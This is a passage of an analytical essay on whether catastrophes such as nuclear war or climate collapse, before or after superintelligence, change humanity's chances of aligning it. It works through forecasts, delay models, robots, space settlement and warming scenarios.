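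Surveys give much later dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. The table applies Aldred's 0.5% to these dates, counting from the end of 2026.

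| Forecast | Years away | Chance of nuclear conflict first |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (35–65% chance by then, Lifland and colleagues) | 1 | 0.5% |
| By 2030 (Patel) | up to 4 | up to 2.0% |
| 2033 (Metaculus median) | 7 | 3.4% |
| 2047 (superforecasters' median) | 21 | 10.0% |
| 2050 (experts' median) | 24 | 11.3% |
| 2065 (experts' upper quartile) | 39 | 17.8% |

The forecasts are for different milestones. Some of these fall short of superintelligence, so the true exposure in those rows could be a little longer. Someone who can't decide between two forecasts can average the risks they imply. Even odds on one year and 24 years give about a 6% chance of an earlier catastrophe, nearly all of it from the 24-year case. Unless people are confident that ASI will come soon, long timelines account for most of the danger from earlier catastrophes.

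*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August forecast from the group that made the November one, gives dates that assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. This suits Aldred's calculation, which requires the date on which AI would have arrived without a conflict. But a deliberate slowdown would leave more time for a conflict to happen before AI arrives.

The constant yearly risk of 0.5% is a weaker assumption. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways AI systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, including new bioweapons and geopolitical stakes high enough to trigger a major war. If the yearly risk of nuclear conflict rose to 2% for the last four years before ASI, the total risk over those four years would be 7.8%, slightly more than over Aldred's 15 years at 0.5%.

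Most nuclear conflicts would not set technology back a century, so the chance of a conflict before superintelligence has to be multiplied by the chance that it causes such a setback. If one in ten conflicts would, and a setback means a loss of 4.5 percentage points, the expected loss is less than 0.02 percentage points if superintelligence is seven years away and 0.1 if it is 50 years away. Both figures roughly triple if the later society faces twice today's risk.

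### What is another year of delay worth?

Short timelines reduce exposure to other catastrophes, but they also leave less time for alignment research. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares these effects. McAleese estimated that an ASI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This figure is a compromise between Ord's 10% for the century, which accounts for a serious effort at alignment, and the 90% or more that McAleese thought plausible without one. McAleese then assumed that each year of research reduces the probability by about one percentage point, so solving alignment would take about 50 years.

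The risks that build up during a year of waiting are far smaller. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts all natural risks together at 0.0001% a year. Adding nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics brings the total to about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than the percentage point gained. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years. Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, add much more risk. Together they come to about 8% over the century on Ord's figures, or 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. A year's delay would still be worthwhile at that rate, but not a delay of several centuries.

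Ord's estimates for nuclear war focus on existential catastrophe, so they may leave out the harm from setbacks from which people recover. Including it hardly changes the answer. If the yearly risk of conflict is 0.5%, the chance that a conflict causes a setback is one in ten, and a setback means a loss of 4.5 points, the expected loss is about 0.002 points a year. With a loss of 14 points it is 0.007, still much less than one point.

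How long to wait depends on how the gain from research changes over time. If the background risk is h a year and the risk from AI at time t is p(t), the chance of getting through both is:

e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting raises this as long as the yearly fall in p, divided by 1 − p, is greater than h. Bostrom attributes this rule to a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the two rates are equal. If p falls in a straight line, as McAleese assumed, waiting is better until p is almost zero. But McAleese also expected diminishing returns at some point, which would make the best launch date earlier. If research instead removes a constant fraction s of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when p has fallen to h/(h + s). With h at 0.083% and s at 2%, that is 4%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that risks of a few percent could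 easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

Bostrom arrives at much shorter delays, usually a few years at most, because he asks what is best for people alive now, who are dying at a rate of 170,000 a day. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. His background hazard is ordinary mortality, which he sets at 1 in 40 a year, about 30 times the existential risk of 0.083%, so waiting does correspondingly more harm in his analysis. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom also meant to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but he says in the forum version of the paper that this work "might never get done". His recommended delays therefore don't answer the question McAleese asked.

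His account of how safety improves is still relevant, though. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, McAleese's one point a year is too high for some years and much too low for a few.

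A model published in November 2026 suggests how much too low. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) considers the 18 months in which a laboratory might go from fully automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts. It assumes a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control if development runs at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the timelines update. In the policy Gan studies most closely, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development path up to a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's wait the laboratory can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest to keep improving safety. Under this policy, the risk falls to 8%.

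That is a gain of 67 points from at most a year's delay, compared with McAleese's one point. But most of the gain comes from how the laboratory uses the year, since at full speed it devotes only 5% of its computing power to safety. Gan also stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The 8% holds only if the research is productive enough for the policy to meet its limits on both danger and delay. If it is less productive, keeping the danger within the limit could take years.

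In Gan's model, but not McAleese's, AI systems already in use can cause a catastrophe in any month. A pause while powerful models are deployed therefore adds to the risk from those models, even though it prevents the risk from building stronger ones. By McAleese's estimate, an ASI built in 2027 would carry a risk of about 45%, compared with 32% for one built in 2040, which was close to the median forecast for ASI's arrival when McAleese wrote.

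### Could a disaster help by buying time?

If a year of delay is worth a point or more, a war that delayed ASI by a century might seem to do the long-run future some good. The formula for the loss before ASI shows when this would be true. A setback raises the chance of getting through the transition only if:

p₂ < 1 − (1 − p)/r

If p is 10% and r is 95%, the later society would have to bring the risk down to about 5%, roughly half of today's. If p is 50%, with the same r, it would only have to get the risk below 47%. The idea therefore appeals most to people who are most pessimistic about the present attempt. This comparison covers only the long-run odds and leaves out everyone the disaster would kill.

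Its weakness is that the estimated value of delay comes from the research people do in the meantime. In Gan's model, a year's delay helps because computing power keeps growing, the laboratory uses it for safety research, and the resulting knowledge still applies to later models. A nuclear war would destroy computers, kill or scatter researchers, and interrupt the institutions that pass on what they know. A century spent rebuilding farms and power stations would not produce a century's worth of alignment research, so the delay would not bring the gain of a point a year that McAleese estimates.

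The survivors might also go through the dangerous stage of AI development faster than their predecessors would have, which would give them less time to align AI. One reader of MacAskill's draft suggested that a recovering civilisation which learned from the records of an earlier one would invest in AI sooner, because the payoff would be clear to everyone. The reader had a collapse after AGI in mind, but people recovering from a war in 2030 would also know that large neural networks work.

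A disaster that delays ASI has the best case for being helpful if it is small. For example, a war might destroy most advanced chip factories and delay ASI by ten years, but spare most researchers. If alignment work continued at half its usual pace, the delay would reduce the risk by five percentage points at McAleese's rate. Any damage to politics or cooperation that raised the risk by five points would cancel that gain. People could also get the same ten years, without slowing alignment research, by agreeing to wait.

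A deliberate delay has its own difficulties. In Gan's scenario, the leading country can wait only about a year before a rival would catch up. Critics of a moratorium argue that each state would gain by breaking it, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states to accept one. Bostrom writes that even if states agreed to a pause, some might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and end up in conflict. He adds that hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leapt forward when the pause ended. McAleese also worried about better hardware, because cheaper computers would let more groups build ASI. In Gan's model, the same growth in computing power makes waiting useful, but there one laboratory controls the computing power and a regulator decides what that laboratory may do.

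These objections also apply to a forced delay, except that nobody could choose its length or end it when the evidence about safety improved. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow frontier development and governments to follow with an international agreement. A catastrophe would slow development too, but it would destroy much of what such an agreement needs.

### Who builds AI after a war?

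Another reader of MacAskill's draft already thought large non-existential catastrophes were important for the long run, regardless of any argument about repeated attempts. This reader thought a big war would probably set back AI development but would also make culture and selection pressures worse, so the AI people eventually built would likely turn out worse. McAleese similarly argues that war or bad relations between great powers make it harder to agree on slowing dangerous technologies and encourage countries to race. A society desperate for solutions is also less willing to hold back a technology that might provide them.

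MacAskill also expects that a recovered civilisation would have worse values. He argues that today's world is unusually democratic and liberal, so if history ran again, the society at the same level of technology would probably be less so. He does not think the case is very strong, and notes that people who live in liberal democracies have obvious reasons to be biased towards it. Another argument is that global wars are less likely under a world government, so the societies that suffer them tend to be more decentralised and liberal than average, and whatever replaces them will, on average, be less so. This argument does not require judging whether the present world is exceptional.

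Survivors of a catastrophe might also have some advantages. They could study which institutions had failed, and would be free of the interests that keep bad ones in place. They might also be more careful. MacAskill doubts this, since he doesn't think the Spanish flu made people better prepared for Covid-19. One of his readers replied that past pandemics probably did improve the response, such as through the rapid development of vaccines. But these pandemics didn't cause a collapse. After a collapse, the memory of it would have to last through generations of rebuilding to make people more careful.

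Even a modest effect on politics would matter. With r at 95%, each point that a war adds to p₂ adds 0.95 points to the loss. If a war raised the risk facing the next builders of AI from 10% to 15%, the loss would rise from 4.5 points to 9.3. Slightly more of that loss would then come from the war's effect on the surviving society than from the chance that civilisation never recovered.

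## Would aligned superintelligence put an end to the other risks?

After a successful AI transition, the number of further attempts at alignment depends mainly on q, the probability that a later setback destroys the aligned systems. MacAskill uses 10% as an illustration. Many people who write about AI would put q close to zero because they expect an aligned superintelligence to remove the other dangers.

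Splitting q into two parts makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that a dangerous period of T years follows the transition, that the chance of a setback during it is h a year, and that civilisation is safe afterwards. Then:

q = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 0.5%, q is about 5% for a dangerous period of ten years, 18% for 40 years and 39% for a century. Someone who thinks q is close to zero has to expect either that the period will last a few years at most or that the yearly risk will stay very small.

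### How superintelligence could prevent setbacks

An aligned superintelligence could help prevent every known cause of a setback. It could design vaccines and disease surveillance systems, find ways to deflect asteroids, and help people settle other planets so that a disaster on Earth would not reach everyone.

Aligned superintelligence might also make war less likely. Fighting destroys wealth on both sides, so there is usually a deal both would prefer, but often neither can prove that it will keep its promises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that AI could help governments make binding commitments and check each other's compliance without exposing secrets. Rapid growth would strengthen the case for a deal, because 80% of a vastly richer world is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. Richer societies also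 tend to invest more in safety and fight fewer wars.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress within a decade. If defences advanced at that pace, the dangerous period might last only a few years.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end the other risks. In McAleese's model, total risk stops growing once one exists, which amounts to setting q at zero. A reviewer asked why aligned AI should reduce the other risks so much. McAleese replied that this follows from the definitions, because an aligned superintelligence is not itself a danger and is powerful enough to eliminate the other risks.

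But the definitions only establish that the system could eliminate the other risks. Its owners would also have to direct it to do so, and foreign governments would have to let it work on their territory. McAleese accepted another commenter's related argument that governments whose interests conflicted with the ASI's would have a strong incentive to go to war against it. Elsewhere McAleese suggests that the first ASI could become a singleton, a single decision-maker controlling the whole world. A singleton would not need anyone's permission, so the conclusion is much easier to defend if one emerges.

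The assumption that aligned superintelligence would end the other risks may come from early plans for an AI that would act on its own authority. One reader of MacAskill's draft had often been frustrated by the assumption over the past 20 years, but couldn't remember any good discussion of it. The reader suggested that it came partly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, whose first approach to alignment was to create such an AI, a superintelligent sovereign. If that had gone right, it would have dealt with the other risks. Companies today build systems that follow instructions from many customers, and aligning one of those would give it no authority over armies or laboratories.

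### Why the danger could continue

MacAskill expects AI to become extremely capable well before everyone trusts it to protect them. An aligned system with universal permission to override national governments is one possible endpoint, but he thinks there could be many chances to make very large mistakes in the first few decades after AGI. Several rival powers might hold superintelligence, and the same technology that improved disease surveillance could make biological weapons cheaper and speed up crises. Another reader thought MacAskill made this point very clearly but didn't argue for it much.

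In a paper with Moorhouse, he goes further and argues that AI would speed up technology much more than it would speed up human decisions. If the last century's history had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a different and much riskier course. Superintelligent advisers could help leaders in such a crisis, but the leaders would still need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

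New weapons would arrive during the same years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that enough insect-sized lethal drones to kill every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar, and a drone swarm currently costs much less to build than to defend against. They conclude that rapid technological progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe "for many years". In the formula, h would rise before it fell. This is a judgement, and they give no figure for the increase. MacAskill also made the argument about reruns, so the judgement isn't independent support for it.

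In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) raises the more radical objection that alignment leaves the main danger in place, because the power superintelligence gives people is dangerous whether or not they control the superintelligence. Deep scientific understanding has both good and harmful uses. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to much of modern medicine and electronics but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that sped up science might uncover what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing more than 90% of people.

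Developers can train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo the training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Armies may never accept such restrictions. Unless a single organisation with aligned ASI becomes dominant, Nielsen expects others to build their own, with aims that sometimes conflict. His conclusion and McAleese's therefore both depend on whether one system or its owners will end up controlling the world.

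The best reply Nielsen knows is that people have usually responded to new dangers with new safeguards, such as the treaty that protected the ozone layer, and that in future they would have ASI to help them. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power might have predicted disaster, but laws and institutions improved. Nielsen answers that institutions may be unable to keep up if AI advances suddenly, and that a simple attack can be very hard to defend against.

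He doesn't estimate how likely it is that a recipe for ruin exists, so his argument is a reason to think h stays above zero, but it doesn't show how large h is. The argument applies directly to reruns, because a technology that killed 90% of people would probably not cause extinction but could easily destroy the industry that kept aligned systems running.

### Which problems can people leave to AI?

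Even if superintelligence could eventually prevent setbacks, people might need to start working on prevention now. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss when it makes sense to leave a problem for later AI, and their clearest example is the search for new drugs. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a manual search today will matter only for the short time before that happens. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late in the period of rapid progress.

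Waiting for AI to solve a problem is a mistake if the problem arrives before an AI that could solve it. The paper includes highly destructive technologies and attempts by small groups to seize power among such problems. AI might be able to help someone make a weapon before any AI can protect the public from it. Defences also take longer to install than to design. To defend against engineered pathogens, the paper recommends stockpiles of protective equipment, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, and networks for spotting new diseases, all of which people have to build and put in place.

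Other problems are best solved long before they arise. Because neither the United States nor China knows which will win the race to superintelligence, they might agree today that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one has won, it has no reason to sign. Rules made early can also last a long time, as the Outer Space Treaty has for nearly 60 years.

Delays in using AI matter too. In 2025, American and British officials working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best publicly available models. The paper also cites a key meeting that American regulators held on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice, which better AI would not shorten.

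A problem can wait for superintelligence if the superintelligence will arrive first, no opportunity to address the problem closes in the meantime, and the people in charge will be able and willing to use the superintelligence to solve it. Preventing a setback 50 years after the transition may meet all three conditions, but preventing one in the first five years probably doesn't, because the defences would have to be ready almost as soon as the AI was.

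### Would robots make civilisation harder to knock back?

Another reader of MacAskill's draft thought 10% was too high for q, because advanced robots would make civilisation much less fragile. Robots don't catch diseases, and they need mines and energy rather than farms. A small number of AI systems could also hold the practical expertise of almost every profession, expertise that today would be lost if enough people died. The reader concluded that a pandemic could cause a serious setback only if it struck before robots reached human level.

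This argument is strong because robots that could maintain a few data centres and their power stations might keep some aligned ASI running, which would make a rerun unnecessary. But the computers would eventually wear out, so the robots would also have to make chips, along with the machines and purified materials that chip factories need.

How soon they could do this depends on how fast a robot industry can grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse make two rough estimates. In the first, if automated factories can build copies of themselves in two years and use three quarters of their capacity to do it, their number doubles about every two and a half years. In the second, a $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock could do $250,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in less than six months. If its owner spent all the profits on more robots, their number would double at least that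 fast.

The paper put production of humanoid robots at about 10,000 a year in 2025. Reaching a billion a year would take between 16 and 17 doublings, or roughly eight years at the faster rate and 41 at the slower one. With h at 0.5%, the chance of a setback is about 4% over the eight years and 19% over the 41. Neither estimate shows when robots could run a chip industry without people, which might take far fewer than a billion robots a year. Both periods would also start later than 2025, because general-purpose robots that year were about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", and people will have to build the first capable ones.

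Robots would also protect against only some setbacks. They would keep working through a pandemic or a famine, but a war could destroy factories, power stations and data centres, and a cyberattack could disable the robots. If q were 10%, with half the risk from pandemics and half from wars, robots would at best reduce it to about 5%.

### How soon could settlements in space help?

Settlements in space could protect civilisation from both pandemics and wars on Earth. If Earth and a space settlement each had an independent 10% chance of losing their aligned systems, the chance of both losing them would be 1%. In practice they would share some dangers, and if one in five of the catastrophes that struck Earth also reached the settlement, the chance of losing both would be at least 2%.

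Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that space settlement would make humanity safe soon enough, points out that it would protect against asteroids and nuclear war much better than against engineered pandemics or hostile AI. He is arguing against the claim that settlement would end most existential risk, which he thinks comes mainly from AI and pathogens. His objection is weaker when applied to the survival of aligned systems, because war could account for much of q. Mars would be a good place to keep these systems during a nuclear war on Earth, provided a settlement there could make its own chips.

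A reader of MacAskill's draft thought that settling space would be hard and slow even with AGI, especially if people could not easily upload their minds to computers, because settlements would then have to keep human bodies alive. MacAskill agreed, and calculated that energy use could double about 40 times before civilisation had to expand beyond the Solar System. This would take 20 years if energy use doubled every six months, and 100 years if it doubled every two and a half years. These figures suggest that settlements around other stars may come decades after superintelligence. They don't set a minimum wait, because people could leave before they had to, and a self-sufficient settlement on Mars would require far fewer than 40 doublings.

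Caution could lengthen the wait for settlements beyond the Solar System. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a temporary agreement not to send settlers' probes that far, so that people could use superintelligence to decide how to govern space before anyone claimed it. Such an agreement might lead to better government, but in the meantime all settlements would be close enough together for one war to reach them all.

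### What if risk falls slowly?

The claim that risk falls sharply after the time of perils affects more than q. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that the enormous value many philosophers attach to reducing existential risk also depends on it. His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same extinction risk R (Thorstad's own symbol is r, which would clash with the probability of recovery):

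Value of the future = v(1 − R) / R

At R = 20%, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v, where v is the value of a single century, so the benefit cannot exceed v.

The picture changes if risk later falls. Suppose it stays at R for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level. Nearly all the benefit of removing a fraction f of this century's risk then comes from the better chance of reaching the safe period:

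Benefit ≈ R(1 − R)^(N−1) × f × value of the safe future

If R = 20%, f = 10% and the later risk is 0.01% a century, the benefit is worth 160 present centuries when the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 27 when it lasts ten and 3 when it lasts twenty. The later risk matters just as much. If it is 1% a century and the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the benefit drops from 160 present centuries to 1.6.

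Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would reduce risk enough to end the time of perils. Richer societies may want more safety, but he thinks new technology causes most of the risk, and each country has an incentive to leave global safety to others. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth. He explicitly sets aside the argument that AI would end the time of perils, so his criticism makes that argument more important but doesn't show that it is wrong.

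One EA Forum commenter objected to Thorstad's assumption that risk stays constant during the safe period, arguing that a larger civilisation should be harder to destroy and that engineers routinely make machines thousands of times more reliable. Risk also need not fall in a single step, and Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk.

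A gradual fall in the yearly chance of a setback can change q a lot. If that chance starts at h and halves every H years, the chance that a setback ever happens is about 1 − e^(−hH/0.69). The table gives the results.

| Yearly risk at the start | Halves every year | Every 5 years | Every 20 years | Every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 13% | 30% |
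| 1% | 1.4% | 7.0% | 25% | 51% |

MacAskill's 10% is thus compatible with a yearly risk that starts at 0.5% and halves about every 15 years. Superintelligence could steadily make the world safer and still leave a substantial chance of a rerun.

Thorstad's result also limits this argument. If the danger lasted for twenty centuries, q would probably be high, but the future would be worth so little in his model that preventing a setback would gain little. The case for worrying about reruns is strongest if the danger lasts for decades and then ends for good.

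### Does the arrival of AI cancel the effects of earlier work?

Aldred claims that short timelines make other work less important. This claim depends on the assumption that work on risks such as nuclear war stops mattering when transformative AI arrives. Michael Aird, another EA Forum contributor, thinks this assumption is at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but not 99% likely to be almost entirely true.

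Aird's reason is historical. Researchers often define transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. But many countries, religions and political systems from before the Industrial Revolution lasted for decades or centuries after it. Early campaigners for democracy or the abolition of slavery affected the industrial world in ways they could have predicted, and not only by changing how industrialisation happened. Work today to improve political decisions or reduce the risk of war might similarly make a setback after superintelligence less likely.

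Suppose a treaty would reduce the risk of war for 50 years, and ASI arrives in ten. If ASI cancels the treaty's effects, the treaty provides ten years of protection. If there is only a 50% chance that ASI does this, the expected protection is 30 years. Protection in the later years may also matter more, because a setback would destroy more value after aligned ASI than before it.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is imperfect because superintelligence could change institutions much faster than steam engines did. Aird also accepts that timing matters. A campaigner for democracy who had known where industrialisation would begin could have focused on the countries about to become powerful.

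## Does work on climate change alter the number of attempts?

One reader of MacAskill's draft thought the argument about reruns made little difference to the value of climate work. The reader reasoned that ASI would almost certainly solve climate change, so a setback caused by the climate would generally come before ASI and therefore add no attempt to align it. The reader was less sure about nuclear weapons, since rival powers might still be close to war after ASI arrived.

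Climate change could add an attempt only if it helped destroy every aligned system after a successful transition. Warming would therefore have to be able to bring down an industrial civilisation and still be dangerous once ASI existed.

### Will ASI arrive before the worst warming?

The world will soon pass 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures, the more ambitious limit in the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme considers this unavoidable. Even on the lowest-warming path still possible, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the programme expects 2.8°C by 2100 on current policies, or 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges.

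These dates could come earlier. Drugmand (2026) notes in *Collapse of a Key Ocean Current System Could Be Locked In* that November 2026 was the first month on record more than 2°C above pre-industrial levels, which most models had projected for the mid-2030s. But one month is not a long-term average, and Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects that the long-term average will cross even 1.5°C only around 2030.

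Tipping points could do more sudden damage. These are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself and is hard to bring back. The one that could disrupt politics soonest is probably a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries tropical heat towards Europe. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 AMOC experts, who broadly agreed that warming will weaken the currents. They also agreed that 20 years of measurements are too few to separate a human-caused trend from natural variation, and that statistical warning signs can't yet reliably detect an approaching collapse. The speed of warming may also matter more than any fixed temperature, according to Utrecht University research described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists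 Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026). So nobody can give a trustworthy date for a collapse. The table shows the available climate dates alongside the AI forecasts given earlier.

| Date | AI | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts by then (Lifland and colleagues) | |
| About 2030 | | Long-term warming passes 1.5°C |
| 2033 | Metaculus median for AGI | |
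| 2037–2055 | | Speculative early dates for the start of an AMOC collapse, which would then take decades |
| 2040s to mid-century | | Warming peaks, on the lowest path |
| 2050 | Experts' median for AGI, if it comes before 2100 | |
| 2065 | Experts' upper quartile, on the same condition | |
| 2100 | | 2.6–2.8°C, with pledges or on current policies |

If Lifland and colleagues or the Metaculus forecasters are roughly right, ASI will arrive well before the worst warming. The expert survey is less reassuring, because its figures together imply about a 40% chance that the world reaches 2065 without AGI.

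If ASI arrives in the 2030s, nearly all the harm from warming will still lie ahead, and some of it may already be unavoidable. A climate-caused setback would then be more likely to come after ASI than before it, unless ASI prevents it. The reader's argument would therefore depend almost entirely on what ASI can do.

### Could warming cause a collapse?

John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), written as research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, is the most thorough attempt to answer this question with the long-term future in mind. Current policy once seemed likely to lead to 4°C of warming. By 2022 Halstead thought 2.7°C most likely, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. He also expected policy to get stronger, but it hasn't. Four years later, Climate Action Tracker still projects 2.7°C by 2100 on current policies, with a range of 2.2–3.4°C,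 and says collective climate action has essentially stalled for five years.

Warming of this size would do enormous harm, most of it to poor countries in the tropics. But studies that add up the damage to farming, health, energy and coasts put the cost of 4°C at about 5% of world output, compared with a world without climate change. Over the same period, income per person would grow by several hundred percent. Some studies that estimate the effect on the whole economy directly put the cost at 25%, though Halstead trusts that figure less. Neither figure is close to a collapse. In the book, MacAskill finds it hard to see how even 7–10°C of warming could lead directly to civilisational collapse (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*). Halstead estimates that reaching about 7°C would require burning all the recoverable fossil fuels.

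The studies leave out tipping points and war, which are what people who fear a collapse have in mind. In an unresolved dispute on the EA Forum, critics argue that a model without war or mass migration can't show how likely either is. Defenders reply that both would have to start with damage to food, water or energy, and that the models put this damage at a few percent. The critics answer that the damage may look small only because the models omit the ways it spreads.

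Halstead did consider the tipping points separately. The most extreme is a change in cloud cover that, in some models, could add 8°C within years or decades if carbon dioxide passed 1,200 parts per million. The concentration was 415 in 2022. People would be stuck in a very hot world for millennia, which would lengthen the time of perils, but Halstead could not come up with a plausible path to 1,200 parts per million. An AMOC collapse is more likely. Its chance in models is 1–5% at 4°C of warming, which is probably an underestimate. It would cool and dry the lands around the North Atlantic and would probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa.

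*Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022) makes the best case for taking collapse seriously. It defines collapse as the loss of a society's capacity to maintain security, the rule of law and supplies of necessities such as food and water. In a local collapse, vulnerable places fail while others adapt. The paper's suggested example is the Syrian civil war, which followed a drought that climate change had made more than twice as likely. In the "broken world", cities and states fail across much of the globe and the survivors live with lasting shortages. In a global collapse, no functioning state or large city is left.

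They accept that climate has rarely destroyed past societies alone and usually did so together with other stresses. They therefore worry that warming might provoke export bans and wars, or leave the world too weak to withstand a pandemic. They present these as possibilities to investigate and give no probabilities. Part of their case also rests on 4°C of warming falling within the likely range for high-emission scenarios, which now look less probable than mid-range ones.

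The number of attempts depends heavily on which of their scenarios occurs. A local collapse would leave aligned systems running elsewhere. The broken world probably would too, because some large cities and national governments would still exist and would have strong reasons to protect their data centres. Only a global collapse would clearly force a rerun. Steel and colleagues think a collapse might unfold over a century or more, which would give any ASI that arrived in the meantime a long time to intervene.

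### Would climate stress lead to war?

War is the quickest way for climate change to contribute to a setback. Halstead thinks the most plausible route is that failed harvests cause civil conflict, which then draws in other countries. Some evidence suggests that countries in civil conflict get into more military disputes with their neighbours. But so far poverty and weak states have done much more than the climate to cause civil wars. Halstead finds it difficult to see how warming could drive a war between the United States and China or Russia. A weaker monsoon would put pressure on India, Pakistan and China, and wars between India and either of the other two are more plausible, though other causes seem much more important even there.

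A war of this kind before ASI could make the attempt to align it less likely to succeed. Lesser problems could too, because governments dealing with crop failures and refugees would have less time to negotiate over AI.

After aligned ASI, a war could lead to another attempt, in which case climate stress would raise q by making war more likely. If such a war accounts for five percentage points of q and climate stress makes it a tenth more likely, q rises by half a percentage point. With p and p₂ both at 10%, the Sisyphus risk rises by 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.10, or about 0.045 percentage points. This is 45 times Halstead's best guess for the total indirect existential risk from climate change (1 in 100,000), but less than half of 1 in 1,000, which Halstead struggled to exceed. Halstead's account of what causes great-power wars suggests that the assumed increase of a tenth is too high.

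### What would ASI have to do?

An aligned ASI could help stop emissions, remove carbon dioxide from the air, or cool the planet directly. Stopping emissions is a huge industrial task. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Carbon Brief. Climate Action Tracker calculates that keeping the overshoot of the 1.5°C warming limit as small as possible would require emissions to fall by about 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in the early 2030s and 9% a year from 2035 to 2050. Cheaper clean energy and a large robot workforce would make these cuts much easier.

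Removing carbon dioxide is necessary for a quick return to lower temperatures, because concentrations would otherwise take hundreds of thousands of years to fall to natural levels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming. If removal reverses warming at the same rate, lowering the temperature by half a degree would require removing 1.1 trillion tonnes, or nearly 20 years of greenhouse gas emissions at today's level. Today's economy could not do this within decades, but one that doubled every few years could.

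Cooling would be the quickest and cheapest of these measures. Aircraft could spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, as volcanoes do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by roughly 0.6°C for over a year. But people would have to keep replacing the particles until someone had removed enough carbon dioxide. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights after 30 years, it would cause a termination shock, in which the warming that the particles had offset would return much faster than it had built up.

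It therefore matters how people use ASI against climate change. A civilisation that cooled the planet with particles could lose that cooling and its aligned systems in the same war. The survivors would then have to rebuild during rapid warming, which would lower r, the probability that they recover. If the civilisation had removed the carbon dioxide instead, the survivors would have a stable climate.

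Politics could slow all of this, since aligned ASI would have no authority to close coal plants and countries might disagree over who decides the global temperature. Very fast growth could also raise emissions for a time, because richer people fly more and eat more meat. Still, climate change should be easier for ASI to deal with than war or engineered pathogens, because there is no enemy who adapts. A country could also remove carbon dioxide on its own territory without anyone else's permission, and everyone would benefit.

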